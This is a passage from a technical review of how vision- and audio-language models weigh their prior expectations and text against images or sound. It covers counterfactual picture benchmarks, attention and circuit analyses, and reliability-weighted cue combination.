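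*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on five kinds of altered pictures, including brain scans in which the tumour region came from a different type of MRI image. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the originals to 46.7% on the altered versions, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. The prompts drew attention to the usual fact before asking the question, so some of the wrong answers may have been caused by the prompt. Both models also got more than a fifth of the original pictures wrong, so contradicted expectations don't explain all of their errors.

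### WHOOPS, ViLP and Visual CounterFact

Counting is a narrow test, since a model may count badly even when it has no expectation. Three other datasets ask for the name of an object or one of its properties:

- WHOOPS contains generated pictures of scenes that defy common sense, such as the pirate with an eagle on his shoulder.
- ViLP pairs questions that have an expected answer with 600 generated pictures that show a different one.
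- Visual CounterFact changes the colour or relative size of everyday things.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses the colour pictures from Visual CounterFact, which include a blue strawberry and an orange elephant. For the strawberry picture, it asks the model what colour this strawberry is (blue) and what colour strawberries usually are (red). A model that answers both correctly can detect the unusual colour and has learned the usual one, so later experiments on that picture can rule out failures of perception and gaps in knowledge as explanations. The study analyses only pictures that pass this check.

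Vankadaru and DuTell combined the three datasets into 2,320 conflicts and used WHOOPS for most of their experiments. They gave a model a statement to complete and compared the probability of the answer shown in the picture with that of the expected answer. They also checked that the model had the prior, which left about 400 WHOOPS conflicts per model.

With clear pictures, the eleven open models favoured the picture's answer in 64 to 82% of these conflicts, much better than the 17% in Vo and colleagues' test. The tests differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is the amount of evidence in the picture. An eagle is a whole object, while a fourth stripe on a shoe is a small detail beside three others that look the same.

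### Image clarity and the strength of the prior

Vankadaru and DuTell tested whether the outcome depends on two things, how clear the picture is and how strongly the model expects the usual answer. They blurred the pictures or added noise in steps, then fitted this formula to each model's choices:

log-odds that the image wins = a · log τ − b · π + c

Here τ measures the picture's clarity. For a blur of width σ, τ is 1/(1 + σ²), which equals 1 for an unblurred picture and falls towards 0 as the blur grows. The strength of the prior, π, is the model's log-odds for the expected answer over the picture's answer when it has no image, relative to the average conflict. The weights a and b show how much each factor matters, and c sets the starting level.

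For LLaVA-1.5, a was 0.31 and b was 0.22. Suppose the log-odds are 1 with a clear picture and an average prior, so the model follows the image 73% of the time. A blur of width 3 reduces τ to 0.1, which lowers the log-odds by 0.71 and the rate to 57%. With a clear picture and a prior stronger by 2, the log-odds fall by 0.44 and the rate is 64%. With both the blur and the stronger prior, the log-odds are −0.15 and the model follows the image only 46% of the time.

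Both weights were positive in all eleven models, although for Gemma-3 the weight of the prior was too uncertain to rule out zero. The two effects were roughly additive. In tests with a fixed input size, the strongest blur lowered the image's win rate by 20 to 48 points whether the prior was weak, medium or strong. On three LLaVA models, the researchers also added a phrase before the statement to strengthen or weaken the prior for the same picture. The models' choices shifted as predicted, which is better evidence that the prior influences them than a comparison of different pictures.

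The formula describes an average tendency but predicts individual cases poorly. It explains only 3 to 10% of the variation in outcomes (measured as deviance on pictures not used for fitting). Given one conflict in which the model followed the image and one in which it did not, the formula ranks them correctly 60 to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Other factors must therefore account for most of the variation between cases, perhaps how recognisable the object is or how the statement is worded.

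Blurring the full-size pictures could mislead anyone repeating the experiment, because some models shrink every picture to a few hundred pixels a side, which removes most of the blur. In three models, the weight of clarity was close to zero when the researchers blurred the originals, but 0.31 to 0.33 when they blurred the pictures after shrinking them.

The same pattern partly held for three frontier models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. All three followed the picture less often as it became less clear. The evidence about the prior is less direct, because the researchers had to estimate the prior's strength from the open models.

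### Editing the object that contradicts the prior

Blurring the whole pirate picture blurs the contradicting object along with the hat, the ship and everything else that suggests a parrot. To find out which part matters, Vankadaru and DuTell edited the contradicting object, everything except that object, or an area of the same size elsewhere in the picture.

Blurring only the object reduced the model's preference for the picture's answer over the expected one by 0.59 to 1.91 in log-odds, depending on the model, so the ratio of their probabilities fell by a factor of 1.8 to 6.8. In ten of the eleven models, editing the object had a larger effect than editing the rest of the picture, whether the edit was blur, noise or a change to greyscale. In the eleventh, Gemma-3, this held only for blur and noise. Turning an equal area elsewhere grey had almost no effect.

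These edits show that when a model reports the eagle, it does so largely because of the eagle itself. However, sharpening the object or increasing its contrast did not raise the image's win rate in any of the nine models tested, and enlarging it by half did not help either. Shrinking it to half its size made the model less likely to report it, and cropping the picture to the object lowered the win rate in eight of the nine models.

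Restoring the object raised the image's win rate only when the picture had been damaged. When the researchers sharpened just the object in a heavily blurred picture, the rate rose by 10 to 35 points in all nine models. A clear picture apparently already gives the model all the evidence it can use, so when the prior still wins, the cause seems to lie in later processing, which the researchers examine in their experiments on attention heads.

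Vankadaru and DuTell tested the frontier models on a crop around the object and on a random crop of the same size. The models gave the answer that matched the picture 83 to 91% of the time with the object crop and 30 to 51% of the time with the random crop. This confirms that the models use the object, but a large difference was to be expected because a random crop often leaves the object out.

A single object may not be as important in ordinary photographs. On NaturalBench, a set of yes/no questions about real photographs, three LLaVA models were 22 to 37 points less accurate when the photograph contradicted the answer they gave without it. But turning the relevant object grey had about the same effect as turning everything else grey. The models' prior on these questions was mostly a tendency to answer "yes" or "no", and had little to do with what they had learned about the object.

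### Why the failure is hard to notice

Suppose that one dog photograph in a thousand shows a dog that doesn't have four legs. A model that always answers "four" will be right 99.9% of the time, and a test made of ordinary photographs cannot distinguish it from a model that counts. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, scored 96.9% on ordinary pictures but failed on more than half of the altered ones.

Following the prior can be the right choice when perception is unreliable. Suppose a model detects 98% of three-legged dogs but also mistakes 2% of four-legged dogs for three-legged ones. In 100,000 dog photographs, 100 of them showing three-legged dogs, it would detect 98 of the three-legged dogs and raise about 2,000 false alarms. Only about 5% of the dogs it identified as three-legged would have three legs, so "four" would be the better answer. This reasoning does not justify the failures in *CounterCount*,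 where people needed only a few seconds to see the right number. But a model should rely more on its prior as a picture gets less clear, and Vankadaru and DuTell observed this pattern.

A person who reads only the text has even less evidence of whether the model used the image. "The dog has four legs" sounds correct, and Vankadaru and DuTell point out that the answer is equally fluent when the model has ignored the image. The reader would have to check the picture, which defeats much of the purpose of asking a model to describe it. The usual answer is wrong in the cases where the error matters most, such as an abnormal finding in a scan or an unusual obstacle on a road.

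Judging text by its plausibility doesn't solve the problem, because the usual answer is the plausible one. CommonGen, for instance, rewards sensible sentences whether or not they match a picture. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, the sentence describes someone petting a cat, which appears in neither the retrieved picture nor its caption. That is acceptable in CommonGen, where the picture is only a source of ideas. If the task were to describe the picture, the petting would be a hallucination, and a common-sense check would miss it.

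Wang, You and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding ME?*, generated simpler follow-up questions about pictures from an existing test of visual common sense. If the original question was why someone is playing a trombone in front of other people, a follow-up might be who is standing in front of whom. The best models of the time often explained a scene correctly but got such details wrong, and they used visual information less than text. A correct explanation is therefore weak evidence that a model understood the scene, although wrong details don't prove that it guessed the explanation.

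Most of these tests require only a number, a word or a choice between options, so they leave out much of what a model does when it writes. *CAVE*, a benchmark of unusual real-world scenes, requires models to describe what is odd in a picture, explain it and justify the explanation in their own words, which they cannot do by reporting what is usual. State-of-the-art models at the time struggled with it, which suggests that the problem also occurs with real pictures and longer answers.

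## Measurements inside the network

When a model is given an image of a pirate with an eagle and answers "parrot", the answer alone does not show whether the visual evidence faded in the early layers or reached the last ones and was outweighed by the model's prior. Researchers often start by measuring attention weights because they are easy to record, but the weights are hard to interpret.

### Two attention indices

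Wu, Tang and colleagues, who define text dominance by attention, measure it with two indices. Let A_T be the total attention that the output tokens give to the N_T text tokens, and A_O the total they give to the N_O other input tokens, averaged over heads (the parallel attention operations in a layer) and over selected layers. The Modality Dominance Index is

MDI = (A_T / N_T) / (A_O / N_O)

An MDI above 1 means that the average text token gets more attention than the average image, sound or data token. The Attention Efficiency Index divides the text's share of the attention by its share of the tokens:

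AEI = [A_T / (A_T + A_O)] / [N_T / (N_T + N_O)]

Suppose a prompt has 100 text tokens and 900 image tokens, and the text gets 40% of the attention. On average, each text token gets 0.4% and each image token 0.067%, so the MDI, the ratio of the two, is 6. The AEI is the text's share of the attention divided by its share of the tokens, which is 0.4/0.1, or 4. The AEI adds little to the MDI, because it can be calculated from the MDI and the text's share of the tokens, q: AEI = MDI / (1 + q(MDI − 1)).

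The table gives averages for the last two layers of each model.

| Model | Other input | Text tokens | Other tokens | Text's share of attention | MDI | AEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Image | 117 | 576 | 72% | 15.63 | 3.36 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Image | 119 | 3,584 | 46% | 33.10 | 14.24 |
| Kimi-VL | Image | 93 | 414 | 47% | 28.39 | 2.59 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Video | 34 | 3,584 | 45% | 86.95 | 47.84 |
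| VideoLLaMA3-7B | Video | 15 | 2,339 | 49% | 157.53 | 76.26 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | Speech | 71 | 80 | 51% | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| ChatTS-14B | Time series | 67 | 33 | 92% | 3.52 | 1.37 |
| GraphGPT-7B | Graph | 597 | 25 | 86% | 0.20 | 0.90 |

By the MDI, text dominates in every model except the graph model. But VideoLLaMA3, which has the highest MDI, directs slightly more than half of its total attention to the video, and GraphGPT, which has the lowest, directs 86% to text. Whether a model counts as text-dominant therefore depends on whether one compares single tokens or whole inputs, and which comparison is right cannot be determined from the attention weights.

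Wu, Tang and colleagues conclude that text dominance typically grows with depth. The reported MDI is higher in the last two layers than in the first two for all ten combinations of model and benchmark, but in four of them it peaks in the middle. In the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, for example, it rises from 9.33 in the first two layers to 92.21 in the middle, then falls to 24.46 in the last two. The figure of 28.39 for Kimi-VL's last layers looks like an error. The paper's averages per token in those layers are 0.0070 for text and 0.0025 for the image, which would give an MDI of 2.8.

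### Repeating the tokens

Wu, Tang and colleagues propose that attention dilution explains the low attention per image token. An encoder turns a picture or a video into many tokens with overlapping content, and the model spreads its attention across them. They tested this by repeating the non-text tokens five or ten times while leaving the text unchanged. With ten copies, the late-layer MDI rose from 1.16 to 8.70 for speech, from 3.52 to 16.25 for time series and from 0.20 to 1.35 for graphs. The graph model thus became text-dominant by this measure without any change in content.

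The index can rise without the model neglecting the input, because the MDI averages attention over heads. Within a single head, extra copies with unchanged scores shrink every weight by the same factor, so the ratio between the weights of a text token and an audio token stays the same. But suppose one head attends only to 10 text tokens and another only to 10 audio tokens. Averaged over the two heads, each token gets 5% of the attention, and the MDI is 1. With ten copies of the audio, the second head divides its attention among 100 tokens, each of which now averages 0.5%. The MDI rises to 10, although half of all attention still goes to the audio.

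The results fit this arithmetic. Multiplying the AEI by the text's share of the tokens gives the text's share of the attention. By that calculation, the repeated input's share of total attention rose in all three models, from about 49% to 59% for speech, from 8% to 12% for time series and from 14% to 19% for graphs. Wu, Tang and colleagues report no accuracy for these runs, so it is unknown whether the copies changed the models' answers. They also note that repetition may disturb how a model encodes position.

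### Removing the tokens

If many image tokens are redundant, a model should still work without them. Wu, Tang and colleagues removed 90% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens on MMMU-Pro, either at random, with FastV or with FasterVLM. FastV drops the tokens that receive little attention at an intermediate layer of the language model. FasterVLM selects tokens before the language model, keeping those that receive the most attention from a summary token inside the image encoder.

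| Image tokens kept | MDI, last layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15.63 | 33.23% |
| 10%, random | 3.49 | 30.29% |
| 10%, FastV | 3.51 | 33.35% |
| 10%, FasterVLM | 3.46 | 33.70% |

With the two selective methods, accuracy barely changed when the index fell by more than three quarters. This shows that most of the tokens were dispensable for these questions, but not that the imbalance had been harmful. FasterVLM also cut the time per answer from 0.42 to 0.12 seconds. Random removal lowered the index just as much but reduced accuracy by 3 points, so the MDI is a poor guide to how well a model can use a picture. FasterVLM also reduced the picture's total share of attention, from at least 28% to about 20%, even though the lower index counts as better balance.

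LLaVA-1.5 does poorly on MMMU-Pro, so the researchers repeated the test on 500 questions from MMBench, where it scored 73.4% with all its image tokens. With 75% of the tokens removed, it scored 73.6% if the removal was selective and 70.6% if it was random. Selective removal of 90% lowered the score to 72.6%. Selective removal clearly improved the score only for video. On 2,000 questions from MVBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 61% with every video token, 64% with the half that received the most attention and 58% with a random half.

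To test whether a model attends to images when it needs them, Wu, Tang and colleagues sorted MMMU-Pro questions into five equal groups by LLaVA-1.5's MDI and tested each group with and without the image. Adding the image lowered accuracy from 20% to 15% in the group with the lowest MDI and raised it from 10% to 30% in the group with the highest.

They conclude that the model attends least to images when images matter most. But in the same figures, the model benefited most from the image in the group where each image token got the least attention relative to text, so low attention per token evidently did not stop the model from using the image. The groups also seem small. All the reported accuracies are multiples of 5%, which would fit 20 questions per group, and a 20-point gap would then be four questions.

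### Meaning per token

A competing explanation for the low attention is that image tokens need less processing. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) point out that an image encoder has already processed these tokens before the language model receives them, whereas a word enters as a vector that is the same in every sentence. They studied PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers and 1,024 image tokens, and repeated their tests on Qwen2-VL-2B and PaliGemma2-10B. Most of the tests used only 100 to 200 examples.

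The first test measured which vectors lie closest to each other at the input. In PaliGemma-3B, the nearest neighbours of a word such as "car" were mostly variants of its spelling, followed by unrelated fragments. In the larger PaliGemma2, however, "vehicle" and "automobile" appeared near "car". The nearest neighbours of an image patch showing a blueberry were patches of similar fruit. The comparison favours the images, because the search for a word's neighbours covered the whole vocabulary, while the search for a patch's neighbours covered only other patches.

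Shanbhag and colleagues next copied the state of the tokens at layers 2 to 4 into layers 15 to 17, skipping the processing in between. They measured how much this changed the model's probabilities for the next word using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes. The divergence was 0.20 for image tokens and 34.23 for text tokens, and the other two models showed a similar contrast. They infer that image tokens enter the network almost fully processed, while text tokens need its full depth.

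Both halves of that inference have problems. The text condition also overwrote the final position, from which the model produces its next word, and this would badly disrupt the output however meaningful the other tokens were. The small effect for images could mean that the last layers no longer use the image tokens. When the researchers put the same early image states into the middle layers, the divergence rose to 0.89, as one would expect if the model extracts image information in those layers.

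In a third test, Shanbhag and colleagues replaced eight image tokens per picture with the word vectors most similar to them. Attention to those positions rose in early, middle and late layers, which they attribute to the words needing further processing. *MaLoRA*'s explanation, that image tokens produce keys outside the range the language model learned to handle, predicts the same rise. Inserting unrelated words as a control would show whether the replacement's meaning matters.

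They also switched off the heads that attend most to images. Without the top 20, the share of captions that another model judged accurate fell from 83% to 66%. Accuracy on questions was 68% with or without those 20 heads, and 72% with 5 or 10 heads removed. The heads therefore matter for captions, but these results don't show that they matter for answering questions.

Image tokens can be both redundant and rich in meaning. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) describes a compression method that decodes each image token into its most likely word and merges neighbouring tokens that share the same word. In a photograph of a beach, forty neighbouring tokens might all decode to "sky". Each has a clear meaning on its own, but after the first, the others add almost nothing.

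Wu, Tang and colleagues explain the graph model's attention by arguing that compact, information-dense tokens attract more of it, while Shanbhag and colleagues argue that semantically dense tokens attract less. Both claims can be true only if density means something different in each. For example, it could mean information that neighbouring tokens lack in one case and processing already done by an encoder in the other.

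The compression test does not rule out a second cause. After 90% of LLaVA-1.5's image tokens were removed, about 58 remained alongside 117 text tokens, and each text token still got about 3.5 times as much attention as an image token. Neither study varied redundancy and meaning separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

### Why attention does not measure use

A token's effect on the output depends on both its attention weight and its value vector. Suppose a caption token has an attention weight of 0.8 and a value of 0.1 towards the answer it supports, while an image patch has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 1 towards a different answer. Multiplying weight by value gives contributions of 0.08 for the caption token and 0.20 for the patch, so the patch has more than twice the influence with a quarter of the attention.

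Information from the image can also reach the answer through text tokens. *What's in the Image?* (2024) describes an experiment that blocked a model's output tokens from attending to the image in every layer. The model could still name prominent objects and some basic spatial relations. When the experiment instead blocked the text tokens from taking in visual information, the model no longer gave meaningful responses. The MDI counts only attention from output tokens, so it would record visual information that arrives through the question as attention to text.

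Wu, Kale and Raghunathan deal with the first problem by including the values. For each input k, they add up what its tokens contribute to a head's output:

u_k = Σ w_j · W · v_j

The sum runs over the tokens j of that input, with weights w_j and values v_j, and W is the head's output matrix. The length of u_k measures how much the input adds to the model's internal state. Averaged over all layers and heads, text contributed more than images in LLaVA-NeXT, and English more than Chinese in Llama-3. The researchers treat this length as a rough proxy, since much of what a head adds may be unrelated to the question, and they do not argue that equal lengths would be best.

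### Shifting the attention

Wu, Kale and Raghunathan raised the attention on the input with the smaller contribution by adding a constant ε to its attention scores. This multiplies the input's weights by e^ε before the softmax rescales them. With ε = 1, an input that had 20% of a head's attention would get about 40%.

The share of contradictions that the models reported rose by up to 43 percentage points for conflicts between English and Chinese texts and by 18 points for conflicts between an image and a text. The image-text result comes from the prompt that asked outright about a conflict, so the gain may differ under an ordinary prompt.

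This causal effect also occurs within a single modality, though. Models tended to neglect the second of two texts in the same language, and raising the attention on it improved detection. On two benchmarks of difficult visual questions, BLINK and SAT, the same change improved LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy by only 1 and 2 points. Most of its errors on those questions must have causes that a uniform shift in attention cannot fix.

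### Where the image's evidence reaches the answer

Vankadaru and DuTell traced the evidence through the layers of their eleven models. Turning the pirate picture grey removes part of the evidence for the eagle and lowers the model's preference for that answer. They ran each model on the colour picture and replaced its activations with those from the grey copy, one band of layers at a time. They replaced them either at the image tokens or at the answer position, the last in the sequence. If the preference dropped as it does with the grey picture, the evidence was at that place in those layers.

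In the first layers, all of the effect came from the image tokens, and in the late layers most or all of it came from the answer position. The evidence has to move at some point because the model produces its answer at the last position, so the useful finding is the depth at which it moves. This ranged from 53% of the way through the network in Llama-3.2-Vision to 74% in Fuyu, which has no image encoder.

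The route the effect took varied more across models, with almost none of it passing through the question's tokens in Fuyu but more than half in Gemma-3. An index based on the output tokens' direct attention to the image would therefore understate image use more in Gemma-3 than in Fuyu.

Vankadaru and DuTell then looked for the heads that carry the evidence from the image. In each model, they used half of the conflicts to choose the 20 heads that push the output most strongly towards the image's answer, and tested those heads on the other half. In ten of the eleven models, replacing the heads' output with its average changed 4 to 25% of the answers that had matched the image, so that they matched the prior instead. Replacing the output of random heads from the same layers did so in at most 6.5% of cases. In Gemma-3, replacing the chosen heads' output had almost no effect. Even in the other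 models, most of the answers that had matched the image still did, so these heads carry only part of the evidence.

Amplifying the selected attention heads threefold made the nine models tested follow the image in 12 to 33% of the decisions where they had previously followed the prior. In eight models, this was more than amplifying random heads achieved. But the researchers had selected the heads using WHOOPS. On the pictures from ViLP, amplifying the selected heads outperformed amplifying random ones in only five models. It also reversed more of the decisions that had already followed the image than the researchers' preset limit allowed.

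They conclude that the image's influence is much easier to remove than to restore. The head experiments alone don't establish this, because the share recovered (12 to 33%) was, if anything, higher than the share lost (4 to 25%). Their experiment on the image tokens is stronger evidence. Deleting 256 directions from those tokens' activations reversed 34 to 42% of the image's wins in three LLaVA models, while no edit to a clear picture raised its win rate. The deletion result held in some other architectures but not in others, including Gemma-3.

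The evidence took much the same path when the picture agreed with the prior. In all nine models compared, it reached the answer position in the same band of layers or the next one, and removing the heads weakened the preference by a similar amount. The models apparently have no separate mechanism for pictures that contradict the prior, so a correction that acts on these heads would also affect how a model processes ordinary pictures.

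The steering methods did not carry over to real photographs. On NaturalBench, adjusting attention left the accuracy of three LLaVA models about as low as before on questions where the photograph contradicted the answer they gave without seeing it. Adding a signal based on that answer raised accuracy on those questions but lowered it where the photograph and the answer agreed, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

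### Separate circuits for text and speech

Cho and colleagues studied what happens to the information in a recording when a model follows a false transcript. They searched Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox for two circuits (sets of attention heads and neurons), one that matters when the model answers from text alone and one that matters when it answers from audio alone. To estimate how much each component affected the answer, they compared the model's activations on a sentence and on a version with one fact changed. For each circuit, they kept the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the original performance, which was about 20% of the components in Qwen2-Audio and 10% in Ultravox.

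Qwen2-Audio's two circuits shared almost no components at the positions of the transcript and the recording. Their overlap there was 0.01, where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 means the circuits are identical. Ultravox's overlap at those positions was more than 0.40. At the question and answer positions, the overlap was 0.54 to 0.89 across both models. Swapping the circuits' parts at these later positions hardly changed performance, but swapping the parts that process the transcript and the recording reduced it almost to chance. The models thus process the two inputs separately and then use largely the same components to answer.

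Cho and colleagues next disabled the circuits during conflicts by replacing their activations with averages. The table shows how often the models then followed the recording when choosing between two answers.

| Model | Altered element | Intact | No text circuit | No audio circuit | Neither circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | Adjective | 33% | 82% | 13% | 45% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Negation | 40% | 67% | 45% | 55% |
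| Qwen2-Audio | Number | 44% | 85% | 13% | 45% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Time | 37% | 79% | 16% | 50% |
| Ultravox | Adjective | 37% | 92% | 4% | 39% |
| Ultravox | Negation | 22% | 81% | 6% | 44% |
| Ultravox | Number | 18% | 95% | 0% | 35% |
| Ultravox | Time | 36% | 93% | 1% | 40% |

With the text circuit disabled, both models mostly followed the recording. They had therefore retained the information in the speech, which rules out a failure to process it as the explanation for their text dominance. Ultravox still favoured the text with both circuits disabled, so some of its bias lies outside them.

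Cho and colleagues go further and say that the text circuit actively suppresses the audio, but the results in the table can be explained without suppression. Suppose the text supports one answer with log-odds of 3 and the recording supports another with log-odds of 2. The text's answer wins by 1, and if the text is removed, the recording's answer wins by 2. The audio signal is equally strong in both cases, but the text outweighs it when both are present. To demonstrate suppression, the researchers would have to show that the audio signal weakens when the text is present.

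They also tried to strengthen the audio through back-patching, which meant recording the audio tokens' activations in a late layer, where they more closely resemble those of the text tokens, and inserting them into an earlier layer on a second pass. Averaged over eight languages, the share of cases in which the model followed the recording rose from 30% to 46% for Qwen2-Audio and from 41% to 48% for Ultravox. With natural voices instead of synthetic speech, the gains were 13 percentage points for Qwen2-Audio and 2 for Ultravox.

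A change that made the models pick at random in conflicts would also bring them close to 50%. General damage is unlikely, however, because Qwen2-Audio's accuracy stayed at about 92% when the recording and the transcript agreed. The best layers differed between languages and tasks, so the researchers selected them for each combination using a small separate sample. A fixed pair of layers still helped Qwen2-Audio on average, but unevenly.

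### Predicting the choice layer by layer

Yan and colleagues, whose triplets combine conflicting text, picture and sound inputs, tested how early a model's choice becomes predictable. For each layer of the open models, they trained a linear probe on the activations at the last position to predict which input's label the model would choose. They used 3,000 triplets per model, split equally by which input the model chose, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

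Probe accuracy was about 30 to 55% in the first 30% of layers. It rose sharply between 40% and 70% of the way through the network and declined after 80%. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B had the highest peak of any model, at about 90%. The rise overlaps with the depth at which Vankadaru and DuTell found that evidence from the image reaches the answer position.

Yan and colleagues conclude that the preference forms in the middle and late layers. Their probes used only the last token position, so they show the layers at which the preference becomes detectable there. The cause could lie earlier, for example in how the projector scales the image tokens, and the probes would not detect it until its effect reached the last position.

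The researchers also used the probes to detect hallucinations. They applied them to yes/no questions about things that were absent, such as an object missing from a picture, and used the predicted preference for the misleading input as a warning signal. They scored the probes by how often a randomly chosen hallucinated answer got a stronger warning than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would score 50%. On POPE, a benchmark about objects in images, the probes scored 87 to 99% across the three models tested. On two benchmarks with sound, they scored 72 to 89%. Probes on the first layer did no better than guessing.

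These scores do not show that modality preference causes the hallucinations. The test included only questions whose right answer was "no", so every "yes" counted as a hallucination. A probe that detected the model's tendency to say "yes" would score just as well, even if it did not measure a preference for one input. Comparing the preference probe with one trained on the same layer to predict "yes" or "no" would help distinguish modality preference from this tendency.

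## How the measures compare and what the right balance would be

Suppose a model has to choose between two answers to a question. The image points to the right answer 90% of the time, the text does so 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The image alone is right on 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of questions, and the text alone on 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%. So when the two disagree, the image is right 36/42, or 6/7, of the time.

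The best policy is to follow the image in every conflict, which gives an accuracy of 90%, compared with only 75% for a model that follows each source in half of the conflicts. The best model has no modality imbalance, because the image is reliable enough to justify always following it. Most of the measures in earlier sections would nevertheless rate that model as completely dominated by the image.

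A good model would still use the text to judge how confident to be, since the answer is right 93% of the time when the text and image agree. A conflict test cannot detect this use because the text never changes the answer.

The right balance also varies between questions. If blur reduced the image's reliability to 55%, the model would do better to follow the text when the two conflict. If the question asks what the caption says, the model should ignore the image, however clear it is.

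### Weighting inputs by reliability

The same calculation works in log-odds. The image contributes ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 and the text ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. When they conflict, the difference is 1.79, which corresponds to a probability of 6/7 that the image is right. This works only if the errors are independent. If a captioning model generated the text from the same blurred picture, both sources would tend to be wrong in the same way.

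For numerical estimates, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, use the equivalent rule. It weights each source by the inverse of its variance σ²:

w_text = (1/σ²_text) / (1/σ²_text + 1/σ²_image)

Suppose a model estimates a length with a typical error of 1 cm from the text and 2 cm from the image. The right balance is then a weight of 0.8 on the text and 0.2 on the image, which gives a combined estimate with a typical error of 0.89 cm. Equal weights would give 1.12 cm, which is worse than using the text alone.

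People combine sight and touch in roughly this way. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman point out that psychologists first thought one sense dominated another. In later experiments, the dominant sense could change when researchers degraded what people saw.

### Whether models follow the rule

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman tested a version of the rule on 2,765 questions, each with an image and a passage that supported different answers. They blurred the images and replaced words in the passages at random, with six levels of each. Their formula predicts a model's log-odds for the text's answer over the image's answer:

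log-odds with both inputs = β_T · e_T + β_V · e_V + π

Here π is the model's log-odds from the question alone, e_T and e_V are the changes that the text and the image each cause on their own, and β_T and β_V are the weights. Suppose the log-odds are 1 from the question alone, 3 with the text and −2 with the image. Then e_T is 2 and e_V is −3, and with both weights at 1 the prediction is 1 + 2 − 3 = 0. Adding 3 and −2 would give 1, because it would count the log-odds from the question alone twice.

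The researchers fitted the weights on cases with at most one damaged input and tested them on new questions with both inputs damaged. The formula explained 80 to 86% of the variation in log-odds for three of the four models and 69% for Gemma3. A rule that followed whichever source the model was more confident about explained 22 to 35 percentage points less, so the models seem to blend the two sources. The fitted weights worked almost as well for new kinds of damage, such as blacking out parts of the image.

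Vankadaru and DuTell's similar formula for images and priors explained far less of the variation. The two results are not directly comparable, because Vankadaru and DuTell's concerns which answer the model favours, not how strongly. Another likely reason for the difference is that they measured clarity by the amount of blur, whereas Barua and colleagues measured how each image affected the model's answer. Equally blurred pictures can differ greatly in how recognisable they are.

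A model can fit the formula well and still have the wrong balance, because the formula uses the model's own confidence. If a passage states that the sky is grey, a model may be 99% sure of that answer from the passage alone, a log-odds of 4.6. But if such passages are right only 60% of the time, the log-odds should be 0.41. A model that weighted both sources at 1 would then follow the passage over an image that supported a different answer with a correct log-odds of 2.20. Barua and colleagues do not claim that the models are optimal, and neither answer counts as correct in their test. The same limit applies to Basavaraj and Chandel's comparison with an ideal observer.

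Ma and colleagues could check accuracy directly because their tasks had known answers. Nine models estimated the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two lines and the straight-line distance between the ends of a maze path. For each problem, the models received a text description of it, an image of it or both. On the line-ratio task, many models gave the image less weight when it was blurred. GPT-5 Mini was almost perfect on the maze task with text alone, but gave the image too much weight when it had both. By the reliability standard, this is an imbalance in favour of the image, even though the inputs did not conflict.

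Llama-4 Maverick's errors were smaller than those of the reliability-weighted reference. The reference is the best way to average two separate estimates under certain assumptions, but a model with both inputs may do more than average, for example by using the text to interpret the picture.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, who introduced the balance point, measure a model's uncertainty by the entropy H of its answer, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more options. The relative uncertainty of the text is

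ΔH = 2(H_text − H_image) / (H_text + H_image)

All six models that Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested followed the text less often as ΔH rose. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often than Qwen2.5-VL, but mainly because more of the pictures were easy for it. The measure accounts for this difference and shows that Qwen2.5-VL had the stronger preference for images, since it kept following them even when the text was considerably easier.

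One weakness of ΔH is that it is the same for entropies of 0.01 and 0.03 as for 0.5 and 1.5, although the model is nearly certain about both sources in the first case. The paper's later conference version, *Beyond Fixed Biases*, reports that the trend also holds with other measures of uncertainty.

Models seem to give an input more weight when it is more reliable, but they don't adjust enough. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested six vision-language models with conflicting cues. As the cues' reliability changed, the models' weights shifted only 11 to 82% as much as an ideal observer's would. Many answers simply copied the text.

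### Shared, unique and joint information

Some questions require a model to compare its inputs, and it cannot answer them by weighting the evidence from each input separately. Suppose a picture shows a cat or a dog and its caption names one or the other, independently and with equal probability, and the question is whether they match. The two inputs together determine the answer, although neither gives any information about it alone.

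Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, separates this case from others. As *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) sets it out, the information that vision V and language L give about an answer Y has four parts:

I(V, L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S

- R is redundant information, which either input could supply alone.
- U_V and U_L are unique information, which only the image or only the text supplies.
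- S is synergy, which is available only from the two together.

In the matching question, all the information is synergy. *GeoPID* (2026) gives a less artificial example. A text praises a tidy bedroom, and the image shows a messy one. Both inputs convey that the scene is a bedroom, but only the text contains the praise and only the image shows the mess. A reader who has both may infer sarcasm, which neither input would convey alone.

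The image alone provides R + U_V, the text alone R + U_L, and both together all four parts. Three totals cannot determine four unknowns, so the method needs an extra definition. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) uses a common one, in which each input's own relationship to the answer stays fixed while the relationship between the inputs varies in every possible way. The text's unique information is the least it adds to the image in any of these cases.

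In the opening example, if the two answers are equally likely, the image provides 0.53 bits, the text 0.03 bits and both together 0.54 bits. The text has no unique information, because randomly altering some of the image's answers would produce a source as informative as the text. The decomposition is therefore 0.03 bits of redundancy, 0.50 unique to the image and 0.01 of synergy. The synergy reflects the extra confidence a model can gain by checking whether the sources agree.

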